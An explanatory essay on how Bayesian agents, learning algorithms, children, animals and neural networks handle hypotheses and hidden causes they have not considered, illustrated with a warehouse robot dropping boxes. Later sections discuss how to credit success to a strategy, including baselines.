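The catch-all can matter even when its prior probability is very small. Fitelson and Thomason (2008) show this with an example in *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories*. An urn holds 10¹⁵ balls, and a series of coin flips decided how it was filled. With probability of about one half, all but one of the balls are marked A. With probability of about a quarter, all but one are marked B, and so on through the alphabet. In each of these cases, the remaining ball is marked Z. Finally, with probability of about 1 in 67 million, every ball is marked Z.

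You draw a ball at random and it has a Z. If you left the last possibility out because it was so unlikely, you would still believe with 50% probability that the urn was full of As, because all the other theories predicted a Z equally badly. If you include it, the probability that the urn is full of As drops to about 3 in 100 million. (The paper prints 3 in 10 million, but its own figures give the smaller number.)

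According to Fitelson and Thomason, an agent can safely ignore unknown theories only if it is sure that none of them would explain the evidence, or if at least one known theory made the evidence reasonably likely. The second condition works because no theory can give the evidence a probability above one. If the robot's 60% hypothesis had given the evidence a probability of one half, a catch-all that started at 1% could not have risen above 2%. After ten drops in a row, it could rise to 99%.

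The condition is hard to apply to a detailed record. At a 60% success rate, any particular sequence of 600 successes and 400 failures has a probability of about 1 in 10²⁹². Some unlisted hypothesis could always give the record a far higher probability, even if only by specifying that exact sequence. The robot would first have to summarise its record, for example as the number of successes in each half of the day, and somebody would have to choose a summary that could reveal the problem.

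Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, give the catch-all a set of likelihoods instead of a single one. If the robot allows every likelihood from zero to one, then after ten drops the probability of the catch-all could be anywhere from zero to 99%. This range doesn't overstate what the robot knows, but it is not very informative. The robot can still compare its listed hypotheses, because the catch-all does not affect the ratios of their probabilities. When somebody proposes a new theory, Wenmackers and Romeijn split the catch-all into the new theory and a new catch-all, which again leaves the old ratios unchanged.

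Wenmackers and Romeijn's method in *New theory about old evidence* lets a new theory gain support from results that came before it. This creates another difficulty, because someone could invent a hypothesis that perfectly fits the robot's last 100 results, then do the same tomorrow. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that their method loses the usual guarantee that an agent will converge on the true hypothesis once the agent has thought of that hypothesis. The paper also offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee.

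### How much should an agent keep in reserve?

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have often failed to think of the theories that later replaced their own. Scientists frequently support a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those they considered. Stanford argued that Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann, in their work on heredity, all overlooked serious alternatives that fitted the evidence of the time about as well and that later scientists came to accept. He concluded that many of today's fundamental theories probably have such unconceived alternatives too.

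Michael Devitt replies that scientists' methods have improved, so the failures of the nineteenth century are poor evidence about the twenty-first. Ludwig Fahrbach points out that the amount of research has grown exponentially, so most of it is recent, and that the most successful theories have survived this recent period. Anjan Chakravartty argues that an overlooked alternative does not undermine the parts of a theory that its successor keeps. Stanford has answered replies like Devitt's by suggesting that peer review and competition for grants may have made scientists less willing to explore radical alternatives.

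Based on this argument, the manager could choose the size of the reserve by counting past surprises. If three of the last ten faults in the warehouse had causes that were not on anyone's original list, 30% is a reasonable starting probability that the next one will too. The manager would have to decide which past faults were similar enough to count. This count gives only the prior probability of the catch-all, not how likely ten drops in a row would be if the catch-all were true.

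### Agents that do not know what they are missing

An agent with a catch-all knows that its list may be incomplete. Economists and logicians also study agents that don't know this. Their standard model has a set of possible states of the world. An event, such as "the cardboard is damp", is the set of states in which it is true. The agent knows an event if it is true in every state that the agent considers possible.

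In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proposed three conditions for unawareness:

- An agent that is unaware of something does not know it, and does not know that it does not know it.
- An agent never knows, of a particular thing, that it is unaware of that thing.
- An agent that is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.

Each condition seems reasonable, but they proved that no agent in a standard model can meet all three and still be unaware of anything. Suppose the robot is unaware of damp. By the third condition, it is also unaware that it is unaware of damp. Call this fact F. By the first condition, the robot does not know that it does not know F. But by the second condition it can never know F, so "the robot does not know F" is true in every possible state. An agent in the standard model knows whatever is true in every state, just as it knows that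 a box either comes up or does not. So the robot does know that it does not know F, which contradicts the result from the first condition.

Even if we drop the assumption that agents know everything that is true in every state, the same argument shows that an agent unaware of even one thing knows nothing, as long as agents still know whatever follows from what they know.

The trouble comes from treating statements as the same event whenever they are true in the same states. "The box either comes up or does not" is then the same event as "the cardboard is either damp or not damp", so the robot knows both or neither, even if it has no concept of damp. Later models drop this assumption. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper, for example, use several sets of states, some described in a richer vocabulary than others. The manager's states include whether the cardboard is damp, but the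 robot's do not.

An agent may also be aware that it is unaware of something. People know that there are towns they have never heard of, although they cannot name one. Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo developed a logic in which an agent can know that there is *some* fact of which it is unaware. The second condition still holds, because it concerns particular facts. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø built a theory of choice on a similar idea in 2017. In their theory, a decision maker gives a probability to meeting a consequence that she cannot yet describe, and may feel fear or excitement about it.

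### Making room for a new possibility

Bayes' rule describes how to eliminate possibilities but not how to add one. In 2013 Karni and Vierø proposed a rule for adding one, which they called reverse Bayesianism. When an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones must stay the same.

Suppose the manager is trying to explain a run of dropped boxes, and somebody mentions damp cardboard for the first time. The manager gives it 20%:

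| Cause | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Worn grip | 50% | 40% |
| Overfilled boxes | 30% | 24% |
| Careless worker | 20% | 16% |
| Damp cardboard | not considered | 20% |

The first three are still in the ratio 5:3:2. If the manager later finds that the cardboard was dry, Bayes' rule restores the original numbers, so adding damp was like ordinary updating in reverse. The rule does not determine the 20%, which the manager has to choose.

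Anna Mahtani objects that the rule's requirements can contradict each other. In her example, you are staying in a flat that your friend Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. You hear somebody singing in the shower and think it equally likely to be Bob or the landlord. As far as you know, Bob is the only tenant, so you also give 50% to the singer being a tenant. Then it occurs to you that there might be another tenant. If you give 20% to the singer being this other tenant and keep Bob and the landlord equally likely, each gets 40%. But the probability that the singer is a tenant is now 60%, so "tenant" and "landlord" are no longer equally likely. You can keep the landlord as likely as Bob and also as likely as "tenant" only by giving the other tenant zero probability.

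The rule therefore needs a way to decide which descriptions of the old possibilities should keep their ratios. One could restrict it to descriptions that don't cover the new possibility, so that it applies to "Bob" but not to "tenant". This removes the contradiction but, as the next objection shows, also makes the rule less useful.

Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility can give an agent good reason to change the relative probabilities of the old ones. Suppose you see your partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter your best friend's house. You suspect an affair. Then somebody points out that the two might be planning a surprise party for your birthday, which you had not considered. You should now think an affair less likely relative to mere friendship, because a party would explain the visit without an affair.

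Suppose that before you think of the party, you give an affair a probability of 80% and mere friendship 20%. A defender of reverse Bayesianism can say that the 4:1 ratio still holds if there is no party. If you then give 50% to friends planning a party, an affair gets 40% and friendship without a party gets 10%. That satisfies the rule, but the total for friendship is now 60%, so the ratio you care about has gone from 4:1 in favour of an affair to 3:2 against. This change depends entirely on the 50% you gave to the party, which the rule does not determine.

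### When no hypothesis can explain the evidence

Awareness can also grow because the agent observes something that it thought impossible. Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026), in *Unintended Consequences*, study what an agent might do next. Their agent has beliefs about several causal models of its world. Each time, it sets some variable from outside, observes some of the consequences and revises its beliefs as follows:

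1. Keep only the models in which the observation had some chance of happening.
2. If the agent currently believes in any of these, update by Bayes' rule.
3. If it believes in none of them, switch to a backup belief about the models that remain. Multiply each model's backup probability by the chance it gave to the observation, then rescale the results so that they add up to one.

For example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. In his model, the bounty makes people hunt snakes, so he expects fewer snakes and a payoff of −1, compared with −2 if he does nothing. But people start breeding cobras for the bounty, some escape, and the number of snakes rises, for a payoff of −5. This increase was impossible in his model, so he switches to a backup model that includes breeding, and he withdraws the bounty.

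The rule does not explain how the governor thought of breeding, because the backup beliefs already included it. Halpern and colleagues describe these beliefs as the analyst's account of how the agent would react, not as something the agent has in mind beforehand.

An agent may also never get the surprise it needs. In another example from Halpern and colleagues, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day, believing that the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, as their model predicts. Only skipping the ritual could show that they are wrong, but they expect skipping it to be disastrous, so they never do. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which the action that seems best produces no evidence that would change the agent's beliefs. They prove that if nothing happens by chance, and the true model is among those the agent could switch to, the agent's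 beliefs and actions always reach a steady state, though those beliefs may be wrong, as the tribe's are.

When outcomes involve chance, an agent's behaviour may never settle. A version of their example uses a robot with two grips. The robot is sure that one grip lifts 75% of boxes and the other 50%, but does not know which is which. In fact both lift 50%, because success depends entirely on something the robot cannot observe. If the robot uses grip A for a while, A's results look like those of the worse grip, so it becomes convinced that B is better. It switches to B, whose results then persuade it that A is better, and it goes on changing grips forever. On average, it takes about 16 lifts to shift the odds by a factor of ten.

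In this example, switching between grips A and B does no harm because they are equally good. But suppose there were a third grip that the robot knew would lift 60% of the boxes. The robot would never use it, because it would always expect at least 62.5% from whichever of A and B seemed better at the time. However long it continued, its success rate would stay 10 percentage points lower than it could be.

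The robot never reaches the third step of the revision rule, because a lift can succeed or fail in both of its models, so neither result is impossible. Even a thousand drops in a row would not make it abandon those models. The same is true of the robot that was sure of 76%. An agent whose models all involve chance may need a test like Gelman and Shalizi's, which can reject a model if it makes the data very improbable.

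Halpern and colleagues also describe an agent that expects to be surprised. For each action it has a guess ξ at the chance of a result that it cannot foresee, and it puts a value *v* on learning something of this kind. The action is then worth

ξ × *v* + (1 − ξ) × (its value if there is no surprise).

Suppose a familiar grip is worth 60 points, and an untried one is worth 50 unless it brings a surprise, which has a 10% chance of happening and is worth *v*. The untried grip is worth 65 on average if *v* is 200, so the agent tries it, but only 55 if *v* is 100, so the agent keeps the familiar one. This gives the agent a reason to explore without imagining what it might find. But the choice depends on ξ and *v*, and the agent must judge both itself because the theory doesn't specify them.

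### Searching for actions nobody has thought of

Sometimes an agent can say more about its chance of discovering something. A Markov decision process (MDP) is a standard model of an agent whose actions earn rewards and move it from one state to another. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) adds an "explore" action, such as thinking during a chess game, which leaves the state as it is but may reveal an action that the agent did not know it had.

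Whether the agent eventually does well depends on how quickly its chance of a discovery falls as it keeps failing. Suppose there is exactly one action left to find, and the chance of finding it on the first attempt is 1/2, on the second 1/3, on the third 1/4 and so on. The chance of still having found nothing after *t* attempts is

1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1),

which is 1% after 99 attempts and keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose the chances are the squares of these, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on. The chance of having found nothing is then

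(*t* + 2) / (2(*t* + 1)),

which is 50.5% after 99 attempts and never falls below 50%. At least half the time, the agent will search forever without success.

Halpern and colleagues prove that whether an agent can learn to do nearly as well as possible depends on the sum of its chances of discovering a missing action over all future attempts, each calculated as if all the earlier ones had failed. If the sum is infinite, there is an algorithm that learns to do this. If the sum is finite, and no single attempt is sure to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee it, even if the agent knows how many actions are missing or what the best one would earn.

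Their algorithm also determines when the agent should stop exploring. If there is only one state, each attempt has a 1% chance of success, and the agent accepts a 5% risk of ending up with a poor strategy, it stops after 439 failures in a row. In *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020) applied the theory to a humanoid robot learning to walk. Nearly all of the robot's possible movements make it fall over, so they treat the robot as unaware of the few useful ones. It discovered several ways of walking forwards and backwards, some of which did not look human.

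The agent has to know its chances of making a discovery to use these results. This is realistic for a robot that picks movements at random from a long but finite list, because its chance of finding a particular one is the same each time. Nobody has such a list of the possible causes of dropped boxes. The theory also deals with missing actions, not missing causes. A robot that discovered grip C might learn to use it without ever finding out that its success had to do with damp.

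*Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) comes closer to the problem of hidden causes. Its agent can start out unaware of some relevant factors and learns of them from an expert's advice. When the advice mentions something for which the agent has no variable, the agent adds one. In tests, the agent found the best strategy in problems with about a million states, compared with about a thousand in Rong's earlier work. The warehouse manager could likewise tell the robot about damp, but only after somebody had thought of it.

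## Do people, animals and AI systems infer unseen causes?

The warehouse robot cannot consider damp cardboard until somebody adds it to the software. Psychologists have tested whether infants, children, adults and animals do better, often by showing them an event that nothing in view explains. Some of the inferences tested are much easier than others. A person who leaves a cinema and finds the street wet infers rain, a familiar cause that happened out of sight. Concluding that some unknown factor must be interfering with one's results is harder.

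### Infants and a flying beanbag

Saxe, Tenenbaum and Carey (2005), in *Secret Agents*, let 12-month-old infants play with a red beanbag so that they could see it did not move by itself. Each infant then watched the beanbag fly over a low wall onto a stage, always from the same side, while a curtain hid the experimenter who threw it. After up to ten throws, the infants saw a test in which the beanbag flew in again and a human arm reached onto the stage, from either the same side as the beanbag or the opposite side.

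Infants tend to look longer at things they don't expect. The 20 infants in this group looked for 6.1 seconds on average when the hand came from the beanbag's side and 8.1 seconds when it came from the opposite side. Another 20 infants saw a toy train roll in instead of the arm and looked about equally long whichever side it came from. So the infants had not simply learned that moving things come from one side.

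In a second experiment, researchers replaced the beanbag with a furry puppet that the infants had seen jump across the stage by itself. A puppet that can jump doesn't need anyone to throw it, and these 16 infants did not look longer at a hand on the opposite side. In a third experiment, 40 ten-month-olds reacted to the beanbag much as the older infants had. Handling the beanbag beforehand made no difference, so they were not just associating it with hands because of the earlier game.

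Saxe and colleagues concluded that infants can infer a person they have never seen. They could not say why infants treated a hand as a more likely cause than a train. It could be because hands are the right shape for throwing, because infants often see hands move things, or because infants already connect hands with beings that have goals. Saxe, Tzelnic and Carey (2007), in *Knowing Who Dunnit*, later found that infants of nine and a half months used the position of a hand or an unfamiliar puppet, but not of a toy train, to predict the motion that followed. Because the puppet was unfamiliar, experience with hands is less likely to be the whole explanation. Kominsky (2022), in *Infants' Attributions of Insides and Animacy in Causal Interactions*, lists the inference of a hidden hand among the well-established findings about infants of seven to ten months.

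However, the experimenters started measuring how long the infants looked only after the hand had appeared. An infant might not have imagined anyone behind the curtain, and might have noticed only when the hand appeared that it was on the wrong side to have thrown the beanbag. Either way, the infants only had to think of a kind of cause they already knew well.

### A toy that works some of the time

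Older children can act on what they infer. Schulz, Sommerville and Gopnik (2005), in *Causal Determinism and Preschoolers' Causal Inferences*, showed 32 children, aged about three and a half to five and a half, a box that lit up when an adult pushed a switch. A metal ring lay on top of the box. The experimenter said the box needed the ring, and showed that the switch stopped working when she removed the ring. She then put the ring back and gave the switch to a helper, who tried it eight times. Half the children saw the box light up every time, and the other half saw it light up only twice.

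The experimenter then opened her hand and revealed a small black keychain flashlight. None of the children had known it was there, and none recognised it. She asked each child to stop the toy from lighting up. Every child had seen that removing the ring would do this. But of the 16 children who had seen the toy fail, 15 picked up the unfamiliar object, aimed it at the box and pressed it. Only 2 of the 16 who had seen a reliable toy did so, and the other 14 removed the ring.

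Schulz and colleagues think children expect a cause to work every time unless something prevents it, so the children took the failures as a sign that something was blocking the switch. The object in the experimenter's hand was a plausible candidate. To test this explanation, the researchers showed another 16 children the unreliable toy and then told them that the switch worked only when somebody pushed it all the way. This explained the failures without a hidden blocker, and only four of them used the flashlight.

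The children in the first experiment were right that they were missing something, but they misidentified it. The flashlight had no effect, and the helper had secretly been pushing the switch only part of the way.

The children also had help, because the experimenter showed them a mysterious object just after the puzzling failures. Civelek, Call and Seed (2020), in *Inferring Unseen Causes*, make a similar criticism of experiments in which puppets moved in a way that contradicted what children had learned about them. Children often chose "something else" as the cause, but the experimenter had already given them this catch-all hypothesis by asking whether one puppet, the other or "something else" was responsible.

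*Toddlers infer unobserved causes for spontaneous events* describes an experiment that relied less on what the experimenter said. Some two-year-olds saw a light come on for no visible reason. When the experimenter later pressed a button that the toddlers had never seen operate the light, 11 of 16 looked towards the light. Only 4 of 16 did so when they had previously seen the experimenter's action turn the light on, and 2 of 16 when the test included only the button. The toddlers who saw the light come on for no visible reason seem to have treated the button as a possible cause, though here too the possible cause was in front of them.

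The fixed-rate robot accepts that its grips work 60% of the time, whereas a child who expected causes to be reliable would look for a reason why boxes fall. That search would help if the reason were damp cardboard, but it would waste the child's time if the failures came from many small causes that change with every box. Children don't always insist on reliability, though. Wente (2017) cites experiments in which children as young as two learned that a cause works only some of the time. In a third experiment, Schulz and colleagues found that children resisted the idea of an unreliable cause but readily accepted that two things might occur together only some of the time without one causing the other.

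### Adults and the missing button

Adults will judge a cause they have no data on. Luhmann and Ahn (2003), in *Evaluating the Causal Role of Unobserved Variables*, told 20 adults that a light had two buttons, but that the records for one of them had been lost. The adults saw ten tests in which somebody had pressed the recorded button, and the light came on every time. In another 20 tests nobody had pressed it, and the light came on in ten. Every test showed a question mark for the other button.

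These records don't establish the lost button's effect, even if only the two buttons can turn on the light. Somebody must have pressed the lost button in the ten tests where the light came on without the recorded one. If somebody also pressed it in the other ten tests with the light on, and at no other time, the light came on in 100% of tests with the lost button and none without it. If somebody instead pressed it only in the first ten tests and the ten where the light stayed off, the light came on in 50% of tests with the lost button and 100% of those without it. Pressing the lost button could therefore appear to make the light anything from 100 percentage points more likely to 50 percentage points less likely to come on.

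All 20 adults still rated how strongly the button with missing records affected the light, although the instructions reminded them that they could decline. When the records for two buttons were missing, 45% of the answers about those buttons were refusals, and when three were missing, 65% were. Politeness alone therefore does not explain why all 20 gave a rating when one button's records were missing.

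In a second experiment, Luhmann and Ahn varied how often the light came on without the recorded button. The 24 participants expected the lost button to be more effective when they had seen this happen. They were about as confident in their judgments of the lost button as in those of the recorded one, which is hard to justify when the data allow such different answers about the lost button.

In his dissertation, *BUCKLE*, Luhmann turned this idea into a computer model, which he and Ahn published in a journal in 2007. After each observation, the model estimates how likely it is that the unseen cause was present. It then uses that estimate to adjust the strengths of both causes. Suppose that the model currently gives the recorded button a 50% chance of turning on the light and the lost button a 60% chance, and assumes that somebody presses the lost button in half the tests. If the buttons work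 independently, the first step gives these results:

| What happened | Chance that somebody pressed the lost button |
|---|---|
| Light on, recorded button not pressed | 100% |
| Light on, recorded button pressed | 62% |
| Light off | 29% |

If the light turns on and the recorded button can't explain it, that counts as certain evidence that the lost button was pressed and worked, so the estimate of that button's strength goes up. If the recorded button could also have turned on the light, the lost button gets only part of the credit.

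The dissertation reports that this model fits people's judgments better than earlier models do. But the model has a variable for the unseen cause from the start, just as the experimenters told the participants that a second button existed. It therefore describes how people learn about an unseen cause they already know exists, not how they come to suspect one. In a more recent experiment with 284 people, Droop, Quillien and Bramley found that participants also infer the state of unobserved variables when they explain why something happened.

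### A lever that reverses

A hidden factor can also change what an action does. Many staircases have one light and two switches. Suppose you don't know about the switch upstairs. For a while, flipping your switch up turns the light on. After somebody uses the other switch, flipping yours up turns the light off. Over a long period, the position of your switch may not correlate with the light at all, even though every flip you make turns it on or off.

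Rottman and Ahn (2009), in *Causal Inference when Observed and Unobserved Causes Interact*, tested whether people can work this out. They showed 36 students videos of a machine with a lever that somebody moved between left and right, while the machine produced blocks of two shapes. In some videos, the lever worked one way for a stretch of trials and then the opposite way for the rest. In others, the students saw the same combinations of lever and shape in a mixed order. They rated the lever's effect on the shape from 0 to 100:

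| Overall difference between the two lever positions | Average rating, long stretches | Average rating, mixed order |
|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 64 | 20 |
| 50 points | 63 | 28 |
| 75 points | 73 | 41 |

The overall difference is how much more often a given shape appeared with the lever in one position than in the other. Both videos in each row had the same overall difference, so the order must have produced the difference in ratings. Students who saw long stretches with an overall difference of only 25 points rated the lever higher than students who saw a mixed order with a difference of 75.

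To test whether the students had believed the longer stretch and ignored the trials that contradicted it, Rottman and Ahn showed another 29 students a machine whose lever and shapes were unrelated over the video as a whole. With long stretches, the students agreed more strongly that "a combination of the lever and some other factor" determined the shape. If they had been ignoring the contrary trials, they should have agreed more strongly that the lever alone determined it, but they did not. The questionnaire had suggested "some other factor" to them, but it had also done so to those who saw the mixed order.

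People seem to assume that hidden factors change slowly. In the warehouse example, grip A does better in the morning and the rebuilt grip B does better in the afternoon. A worker who watched the robot would have a good chance of noticing that something changes which grip is better. If the same worker saw only a shuffled log, they would probably conclude that the grips were equally good. If the dispatcher called the robot at random hours, the hidden factor would not change slowly from one attempt to the next, and watching would not help much.

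### Gold mines with a hidden agent

Knowing about a hidden cause is only useful if it changes how an agent learns from results. In 2019, Dorfman and colleagues developed a task to study this in adults. In *The hidden agent of decision making* (2020), Cohen and Nussenbaum describe what happened when they and their colleagues gave the task to 90 people aged 7 to 25.

The participants repeatedly chose between two gold mines, one of which yielded gold more often. They played in three territories, each with its own hidden agent. A millionaire sometimes replaced all the rocks in both mines with gold, and a robber sometimes replaced all the gold with rocks. A sheriff sometimes mixed the gold and rocks so that each mine was equally likely to give either. The participants knew which territory they were in, but not when the agent had intervened.

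In the robber's territory, any gold must have come from the mine, but the robber may have caused any rocks. Suppose the robber strikes on 30% of turns and a participant believes a mine contains gold 80% of the time. That participant should expect rocks on 44% of turns (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2). When rocks appear, there is a 68% chance that the robber struck (0.3 ÷ 0.44), so the rocks should have only about a third of their usual influence on the participant's estimate of the mine.

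The researchers tested several models of learning against the participants' choices. Models that discounted results in this way best fitted the choices of adolescents and adults. Children understood what the hidden agents did, but a simpler model fitted their choices better. That model learned from every result as though the agents did not exist.

The children's approach was a reasonable way to find the better mine. The robber is a background cause, because he strikes regardless of which mine the participant picks. With the numbers above, a mine that contains gold 80% of the time gives the participant gold on 56% of turns, compared with 14% for a mine that contains gold 20% of the time. A child who only counted nuggets would soon prefer the better mine. Discounting can even slow learning, because someone who wrongly believes that a mine is good will blame its rocks on the robber and take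 longer to give it up.

The experimenters had told participants in this task about the robber, so the experiment shows only that adults can allow for a hidden cause they already know about. Suspecting a robber without any warning would be a much harder inference.

### Chimpanzees and falling balls

Animals cannot say what they think caused a result, and the dispute over Skinner's pigeons shows how hard it is to infer this from their habits. Researchers therefore look for tasks in which an animal that understands the cause would behave differently from one that has only learned which events occur together.

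In one experiment, great apes found food in a cup when an experimenter shook it and it rattled. They did not find the food when the experimenter instead played a recording of the rattle over the right cup. This suggested they understood that the food made the noise. Critics objected that the recording did not sound the same as a real cup, and that the apes might merely have learned that shaking and rattling together signalled food.

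Civelek and colleagues dropped a ball with a reward inside into an opaque forked tube that led to two boxes. The participant also heard a sound, always a ding for one box and a clack for the other. In one condition the sound came after the drop, as though the ball had made it on landing. In the other the sound came first, so the ball couldn't have caused it. Hidden motors and a second ball produced the same sounds in both conditions, so a participant who only linked sounds with boxes should have done equally well in each.

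The researchers tested 129 children aged three to six, giving each child 20 trials. Four-year-olds found the ball 62% of the time when the sound came after the drop and 50% of the time, the same as guessing, when it came before. Five-year-olds found it 55% and 48% of the time, respectively. Six-year-olds found it 60% of the time in both conditions, perhaps because children of that age take even an arbitrary sound as a hint. Three-year-olds did no better than chance in either condition.

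Eleven chimpanzees, aged 7 to 41, also performed at chance in both conditions. Neither the chimpanzees nor the three-year-olds did better in a simpler task with shaken boxes, though the three-year-olds scored 67% when the experimenter described the task in causal terms. Civelek and colleagues acknowledge that the chimpanzees may be unable to reason about unseen causes, but the animals may also just find it hard to learn from differences between sounds. Even the four-year-olds were wrong on more than a third of trials, so a small group of animals could fail this task without lacking the ability.

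### Rats that make their own tone

In 2006 Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues tested whether rats distinguish observing an event from producing it. The rats first learned that a light sometimes came before a tone and sometimes before food. They later got a lever, and pressing it sounded the tone for some rats, while others heard the tone regardless of what they did.

If the light causes both the tone and the food, a tone that comes by itself suggests that the light has been on, perhaps unnoticed, and that food may be coming. A tone that the rat has produced carries no information about the light. In the notation of causal inference, P(food | tone) should be higher than P(food | do(tone)). The rats searched for food less after a tone they had produced than after one that came by itself. They seemed to avoid the mistake of the program that changed the barometer reading and then treated it as evidence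 about the weather.

Blaisdell and colleagues concluded that the rats had a causal model in which the light was a common cause. *Causal reasoning in rats' behaviour systems* (2018) replies that other causal models fit the same training and results. It also discusses an earlier objection that the rats never received the tone and the food together during training. A learner that took the training literally would conclude that the tone meant *no* food, and would not search for food after hearing it. The paper answers that the theory behind the experiment does not specify how an animal acquires its causal model. That removes the contradiction but makes the theory harder to test, because almost any training might then lead to the required model.

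Another, simpler explanation is that a rat that has just pressed a lever is at the lever and not at the food tray. Blaisdell's team partly answered this by showing that rats that had learned to expect food together with a noise searched for food just as much when their own lever press produced the noise. Even on the most generous reading, though, the unseen cause was a light that the rats had already seen many times.

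### A network that learned to keep time

In the experiment closest to the two-grip robot's situation, Labash, Stelzer and colleagues trained a neural network to control a simulated rabbit on a grid of 25 cells (*Emergence of Adaptive Circadian Rhythms in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Each day has 20 steps of light and 20 of darkness. The rabbit earns a point for each piece of food and loses 2.5 points for every step it spends outside its burrow at night. It can see whether it is light, but not how long the light will last.

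The food is at least four steps from the burrow, so a rabbit that set off home when darkness fell would lose about 10 points a night, the value of ten pieces of food. To do well, it has to leave before dark. The light changes every 20 steps, so the rabbit can tell when to leave from a record of recent observations, but not from a single one. Labash and colleagues gave the network a memory layer, which carries information from one step to the next, but no clock.

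The researchers trained the network on 37,500 episodes of four days each. The trained rabbit left the food before dark and nearly always got home on time or within four steps of nightfall. To find out whether it was keeping time or only reacting to the light, they used a test from the study of circadian rhythms, the daily cycles of living things. They ran the normal cycle for four days, then left the light permanently on or off. The memory layer's activity kept rising and falling about once every 40 steps, and the rabbit's behaviour kept a daily rhythm too.

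This internal clock developed during training. When the researchers tested the untrained network in constant light, its activity did not oscillate. A roughly one-day rhythm appeared after about 55 episodes and grew stronger until about the hundredth. When the researchers shifted the cycle of light and dark, as a flight across time zones would, the clock reset and the rabbit adjusted without further training.

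The network thus learned to track the time of day, which it could not observe and had not been given a variable for. But its training made the time learnable, because the cycle never varied, changes of light marked its stages, and the rabbit lost points whenever it got the time wrong. Over 150,000 simulated days, the training method adjusted the network's connections in whatever direction improved the score, and an internal clock improved it. The network never had to conclude that a cause was missing.

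The clock was closely fitted to the rabbit's training. Every training episode ended after four days, so nothing the rabbit did on the fourth night could affect a later reward. When the researchers ran the simulation for eight days, activity in the memory layer dropped on the fourth night, and from the fifth day the rabbit left its burrow a few steps late.

A similar network could probably learn to run the warehouse where grip A is better in the morning and the rebuilt grip B is better in the afternoon, as long as the boxes arrived in their normal order. But if every day of training had been dry, the network would not have been trained to handle a wet month.

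Positing a cause that played no part in training is a different ability. Liang and Boularias's program, which adds timers to its own model, comes closer to it, but its designers built in the search. Lange and Kording think people are good at building a new causal model on the spot in an unfamiliar situation, and they want machine learning to imitate this. They argue for this without testing any system. A small network with one task is also poor evidence about what large, general-purpose models can do.

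The simulated rabbit was not equipped to infer an unseen cause. The researchers had stopped changing the network's connections before they left the light on, so it could not learn anything from four days without a night. A person in the same position would soon have wondered why it wasn't getting dark.

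## When can success be credited to the learned strategy?

The simulated rabbit nearly always got home safely because its network had learned to keep time, but in a longer simulation it began leaving its burrow late on the fifth day. A strategy that explains an agent's success may therefore still fail under other conditions. An agent may also succeed for reasons other than its strategy.

### Three claims about one grip

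Suppose an engineer builds grip D, whose sticky pads hold dry cardboard well but slip on damp cardboard. It lifts 90% of dry boxes and 20% of damp ones, compared with 80% and 40% for grip A. The manager tests it one morning, when every box is dry, and flips a coin for each box to choose between D and A. As expected, D lifts 90% of its boxes and A lifts 80%. The manager might now make any of these claims:

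- the robot succeeded with grip D;
- grip D caused some of that success, because the robot would have lifted fewer boxes with A;
- grip D would also beat A at other times and in other warehouses.

The manager can support the claim that the robot succeeded just by counting boxes. The coin flip supports the claim that D caused some of the success, because it stops every other cause from favouring either grip. But this trial, like the trial of grip C in the wet month, does not support the claim about other times and places. That claim is false here, because D lifts half as many boxes as A in the afternoon, and over a whole day it lifts 55% to A's 60%.

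If a share *m* of the boxes is dry, D's lead over A in percentage points is

10*m* − 20(1 − *m*) = 30*m* − 20.

So D is the better grip only when more than two thirds of the boxes are dry. The morning trial measured D's advantage only at *m* = 1.

The manager could fix this by running the trial at hours chosen at random from the whole working day. The manager wouldn't need to know about damp, but the result would apply only to warehouses with the same mix of conditions. A manager who knew about damp could measure D's lead separately on dry and damp boxes, then use the formula to predict D's lead in any warehouse, provided nothing else changes how the grips compare.

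A strategy can also deserve credit when the agent mostly fails. In the afternoon the robot drops 60% of its boxes with grip A, but it would drop 80% with grip D.

Credit for a single box is harder to assign. Out of 100 dry boxes, D lifts 90 and A would lift 80, so A would have dropped at least 10 of the boxes that D lifts. It would have dropped at most 20 of them, because it drops only 20 in all. For any box that D lifted, the chance that it came up only because the robot used D is therefore between 11% and 22%, and the trial can't narrow this range.

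### Compared with what?

How much credit grip D deserves also depends on what the robot would have done instead. For dry boxes, the possibilities include:

| Alternative | Success rate | D's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the box alone | 0% | 90 points |
| Choose A or D by coin flip | 85% | 5 points |
| Always use A | 80% | 10 points |

An alternative used in this way for comparison is called a baseline. Doing nothing is a useful baseline when good results might come anyway. Skinner's pigeons would have received just as much food if they had stood still, so the food can't be credited to their turning and hopping.

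A baseline can also show that a seemingly respectable score is poor. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) asked the language model GPT-4o the same physics question 6,930 times. The question lists four statements about batteries and light bulbs, only one of which is true. An answer earns a quarter of a point for each true statement it selects and each false statement it leaves out. GPT-4o averaged 0.632 out of 1.

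Tschisgale and Wulff don't compare this with a baseline, but one can calculate two from their scoring rule. Selecting one statement at random would average 0.625, and selecting none would score 0.75. By this measure, GPT-4o did about as well as a guess and worse than a blank answer. (A worked example in the paper gives a different score from the one the rule implies, apparently by mistake.)

### Does assigning credit require a model?

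A learning agent has to decide which parts of its strategy to change after a good or bad result. Abram Demski calls this the credit assignment problem and argues in *The Credit Assignment Problem* that solving it requires some kind of model. When a company's profits fall, for example, its managers can use what they know about the business to work out whether the cause was poor products or expensive production. If the whole economy is doing badly, they may be right to ignore the result.

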